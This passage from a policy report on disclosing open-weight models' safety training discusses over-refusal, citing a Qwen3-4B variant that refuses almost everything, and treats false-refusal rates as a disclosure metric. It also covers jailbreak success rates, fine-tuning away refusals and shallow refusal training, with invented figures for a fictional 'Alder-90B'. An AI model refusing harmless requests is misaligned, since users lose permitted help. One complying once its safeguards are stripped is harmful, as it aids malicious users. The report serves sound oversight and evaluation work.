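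Next, the developer marks which kinds of alignment training it used, including safety-specific tuning, and whether people or AI systems provided the feedback. If an AI system did, the developer names it and gives the share of its judgements that people checked. Later sections cover red-teaming, role-play and multi-turn attacks, jailbreak success rates, and how much effort it would take to remove the safeguards. Anyone who fine-tunes the model and releases the result should update the card.

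The card would do more than any of the laws to fill the emptiest row of the comparison grid, which covers who wrote or labelled the answers. But it has no entry for the number of safety examples or for refusals of harmless requests. A model that refuses almost everything, like the version of Qwen3-4B that Alibaba trained with a safety-only reward, could therefore get an excellent safety card.

Benchmark scores are optional on the card because Chae and colleagues consider a model's origins more important. That makes sense for a company that wants to know what its model inherited, but it makes the card harder to verify. Outsiders can check a score by rerunning the benchmark, and they have no similar way to check a developer's account of how it hired annotators.

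### Results before and after safeguards

The research organisation FAR.AI argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should test every model twice, once without safeguards to show what it could help a malicious user do, and once with safeguards, under attack, to show how well they work. FAR.AI demonstrated this on four older closed models, using a chemistry quiz and a set of dangerous requests based on the same questions.

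| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

FAR.AI had no access to versions without safeguards, so it used the quiz as a substitute, because the questions were harmless enough not to trigger refusals. Based on these results, FAR.AI thought o1 appeared safe to offer online as long as nobody could steal its weights or fine-tune away its refusals. Anyone can download and fine-tune an open-weight model, so the decision to release one should depend most on the test without safeguards. The test with safeguards shows how the model is likely to behave for ordinary users.

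"Without safeguards" can also describe either a copy saved just before safety training, which shows what that training contributed, or a finished model that someone has retrained to comply, which shows what an attacker would get. The two can differ because even a base model may refuse some requests, so open-weight developers should report results for both.

The first test takes few resources if safety training was a separate stage, because the developer only has to run the same prompts on a copy saved before that stage. If the developer mixed safety examples into the rest of training, the test would need an extra training run without them, perhaps on a smaller model. Retraining a model just to stop it from refusing also takes few resources. Adding specialist skills, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, takes far more, so a rule could reserve that test for the most capable models.

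As a minimum, FAR.AI would accept a company disclosing only whether its model exceeds a danger threshold the company set in advance, rather than the full scores. That gives an attacker almost no useful information, but outsiders also need to know the threshold, which OpenAI kept private for gpt-oss.

### Hosting sites and peer review

Hosting sites can influence developers whom the law doesn't cover. Nearly all of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face have a model card, but the card's sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional. The site could require developers to report both error rates before it includes a popular model in its rankings. Chae and colleagues suggest similar incentives, including safety badges and greater visibility for well-documented models.

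Model cards on Hugging Face include structured data, so software could check that a developer had filled in the numbers, but not that they were true. Casper and colleagues note that hosting sites already struggle to identify models that break their content rules, and that testing thousands of models after tampering would take a lot of computing. A strict rule might also drive developers to a rival site such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Rewarding disclosure is therefore more realistic than banning models that lack it.

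Conferences and journals have expert reviewers who can ask follow-up questions. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, already has a checklist where authors report whether they describe safeguards for releasing high-risk models. Editors could ask for more, such as both error rates and the source of the safety data. But many developers publish their technical reports without submitting them anywhere. Even when they submit one, the answers may come late, as with R1, whose fuller safety account appeared eight months after the weights.

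### What only vetted evaluators should see

Some details, such as prompts about biological weapons, could help attackers. Under tiered disclosure, the developer publishes most of the account of its safety post-training and shows the sensitive parts only to evaluators it has vetted. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* recommends giving government AI security institutes access to models without safeguards, under strict security.

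Thinking Machines did something similar when it had Scale AI test Inkling against its unpublished behaviour spec. For later models, Thinking Machines proposes giving vetted safety researchers access to a model's internal workings, because researchers learned that refusals are shallow by studying open weights. In some models, for example, refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

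Inkling also shows the main weakness of tiers: developers may put too much in the private tier. Publishing a list of what a model should refuse helps attackers very little, since they can find out by asking the model. A good rule would make publication the default and require developers to state what they withheld, why, and who saw it.

Evaluators also need some independence. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise legal protection to researchers who test their safeguards in good faith, and even put legal or technical obstacles in their way. In the EU, the Commission can demand access to a model it is evaluating. A regulation published on EUR-Lex covers how it gets that access, including through the model's source code, and how it appoints independent experts.

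The voluntary proposals have different strengths:

| Proposal | Cost to the developer | Can outsiders check it? | Help to attackers | Models it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety card | Low to moderate, with many entries | Test results yes, heritage mostly no | Little | Those whose developers volunteer |
| Results before and after safeguards | Low, unless retraining adds skills | Final scores yes, earlier ones only with a saved copy | Little, if the developer keeps the retrained version private | Those whose developers volunteer |
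| Hosting-site conditions | Low | The site can check only that an entry exists | Little | Most popular open-weight models |
| Peer review | Moderate, mainly in time | Reviewers can ask for evidence | Little | Few |
| Tiered disclosure | Moderate, for contracts and security | Vetted evaluators can | Little, unless something leaks | Those whose developers cooperate or face a regulator |

The best approach would combine a short public disclosure with results before and after safeguards, private disclosure of the dangerous details, and rewards from hosting sites for developers who take part.

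### One page for an invented model

The following disclosure is for Alder-90B, an invented model with 90 billion parameters. The figures are also invented, but a developer that had done this work would already have most of the real equivalents on file.

| Item | Published | Kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | Refuse help with mass-casualty weapons, working malware and sexual content involving minors. Answer with care on self-harm and drug doses. Answer questions on crime in history, fiction and defensive security. Full rules published with the weights. | Detailed examples on biology and chemistry, seen by two outside laboratories |
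| Safety data | 60,000 examples, compared with 2 million for other skills: 36,000 harmful requests and 24,000 harmless look-alikes. A public collection supplied 20,000 prompts and Alder-400B, the company's larger model, generated the rest. | 1,500 prompts about weapons |
| Who wrote the answers | Alder-400B wrote 55,000. Thirty trained annotators wrote 5,000 and checked a random 3,000 of the others, correcting 4%. | Annotators' names |
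| Method and reward | A separate round of fine-tuning after capability training, then reinforcement learning on 8,000 safety prompts. Penalties for unsafe answers and for refusing harmless requests. | Nothing |
| Test design | 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, none used in training. A public guard model graded the answers and people checked 300. No outside filter. English and Spanish only. | Half of the prompts, so that nobody can train on them |
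| Malicious retraining | 500 training steps to remove refusals, with no added skills. | Training data and retrained weights |
| Protections missing from the download | The hosted service has a filter for weapons and self-harm. The weights don't include it. | The filter's exact rules |

The company ran the same tests on three versions of the model:

| Result | Before safety training | As released | Retrained to comply |
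|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 61% | 9% | 98% |
| Harmful requests answered, with jailbreaks that adapt to the model | 74% | 31% | 98% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Biology test score (best existing open-weight model: 42%) | 38% | 12%, with many refusals | 40% |

A clinic could learn from this page that Alder refuses about one in 25 harmless requests that sound dangerous, and that the clinic should add its own self-harm filter. A security researcher could see that the released model's low biology score comes from refusals, and that the retrained version scores slightly below a model already available for download. An attacker could learn that retraining works, but that is already well known.

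The page would get a rating of "described" on all seven safety rows of the comparison grid. For a rating of "enough to repeat" on most of them, the company would also have to publish its data, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. Publishing the data would be more useful to researchers, but a minimum rule shouldn't require it of every company.

### Who should have to fill it in

A student who fine-tunes Alder to write recipes shouldn't have to produce this page from scratch. The student could link to the original disclosure, describe what changed and rerun the two public sets of prompts. Rerunning them takes little compute and would show whether fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals.

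Chae and colleagues suggest stricter duties for original developers as training compute, benchmark performance or the scale of deployment rises. Compute alone is a poor trigger because many important models fall below the EU's threshold. Downloads are a better measure of how many people a poor description affects, but nobody knows them before release. A rule could require the full page for any model above a modest compute threshold, and give other developers a few months to complete it once their model becomes popular.

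### Box-ticking and false claims

A developer could fill in even a short form without telling readers much. It could call its behaviour policy "industry standard", or test its model on harmful prompts that any model would refuse. Numbers and named sources are harder to fake than ticked boxes, and publishing half of the test prompts lets readers judge how hard they were. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* recommends standard, machine-readable documentation to prevent "transparency washing", and more information on the human labour behind training data. Few developers disclose this about the data they use to train refusals.

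Outsiders can check the results for the released model themselves. Suppose a tester writes 500 new harmful prompts of the same kind as Alder's. If the true rate of harmful answers is 9%, the tester's result should fall within this distance of it about 95% of the time:

1.96 × √(0.09 × 0.91 / 500) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

A result of 20% would therefore be very unlikely to come from chance. It could still come from harder prompts, so the tester should first rerun the published ones. If those also gave 20%, the company would need to explain why its published result was different.

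The other claims are harder to check. Nobody can tell from the weights whether 30 annotators wrote 5,000 answers, or how the model behaved before safety training. The company could release the version from before safety training, as Ai2 does, or share it with a government institute if it is too capable to release. Employees would know if the data claims were false, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a tool for whistleblowers. SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A similar ban for the figures on this page would give companies a reason to be accurate even where outsiders can't check.

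### Developers the law doesn't reach

The EU's first requests went to companies in Asia as well as the West, so being based in China doesn't put a developer out of its reach. The open-source exemption is the bigger obstacle to applying EU rules to a model like Qwen3. SB 53 and the RAISE Act can apply to foreign companies in principle, but their thresholds exclude nearly all open-weight models.

Voluntary pressure has had some effect on these developers. DeepSeek's December policy commits it to including a risk statement in its model cards, and the transparency index has led companies that submitted reports to disclose new information. Chinese developers also prepare annotation rules and refusal tests for their own regulators, so filling in much of the page would take them little extra work. A Hugging Face requirement would probably influence them more than an EU fine, because they want developers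 abroad to adopt their models.

No reporting rule can be enforced against someone who anonymously uploads a version of Alder with its refusals removed. Hosting sites can delete the copies they find, but others will remain. For other releases, a standard reporting page would make omissions easy to spot, and a clinic comparing two models could ask why one doesn't report a false refusal rate.
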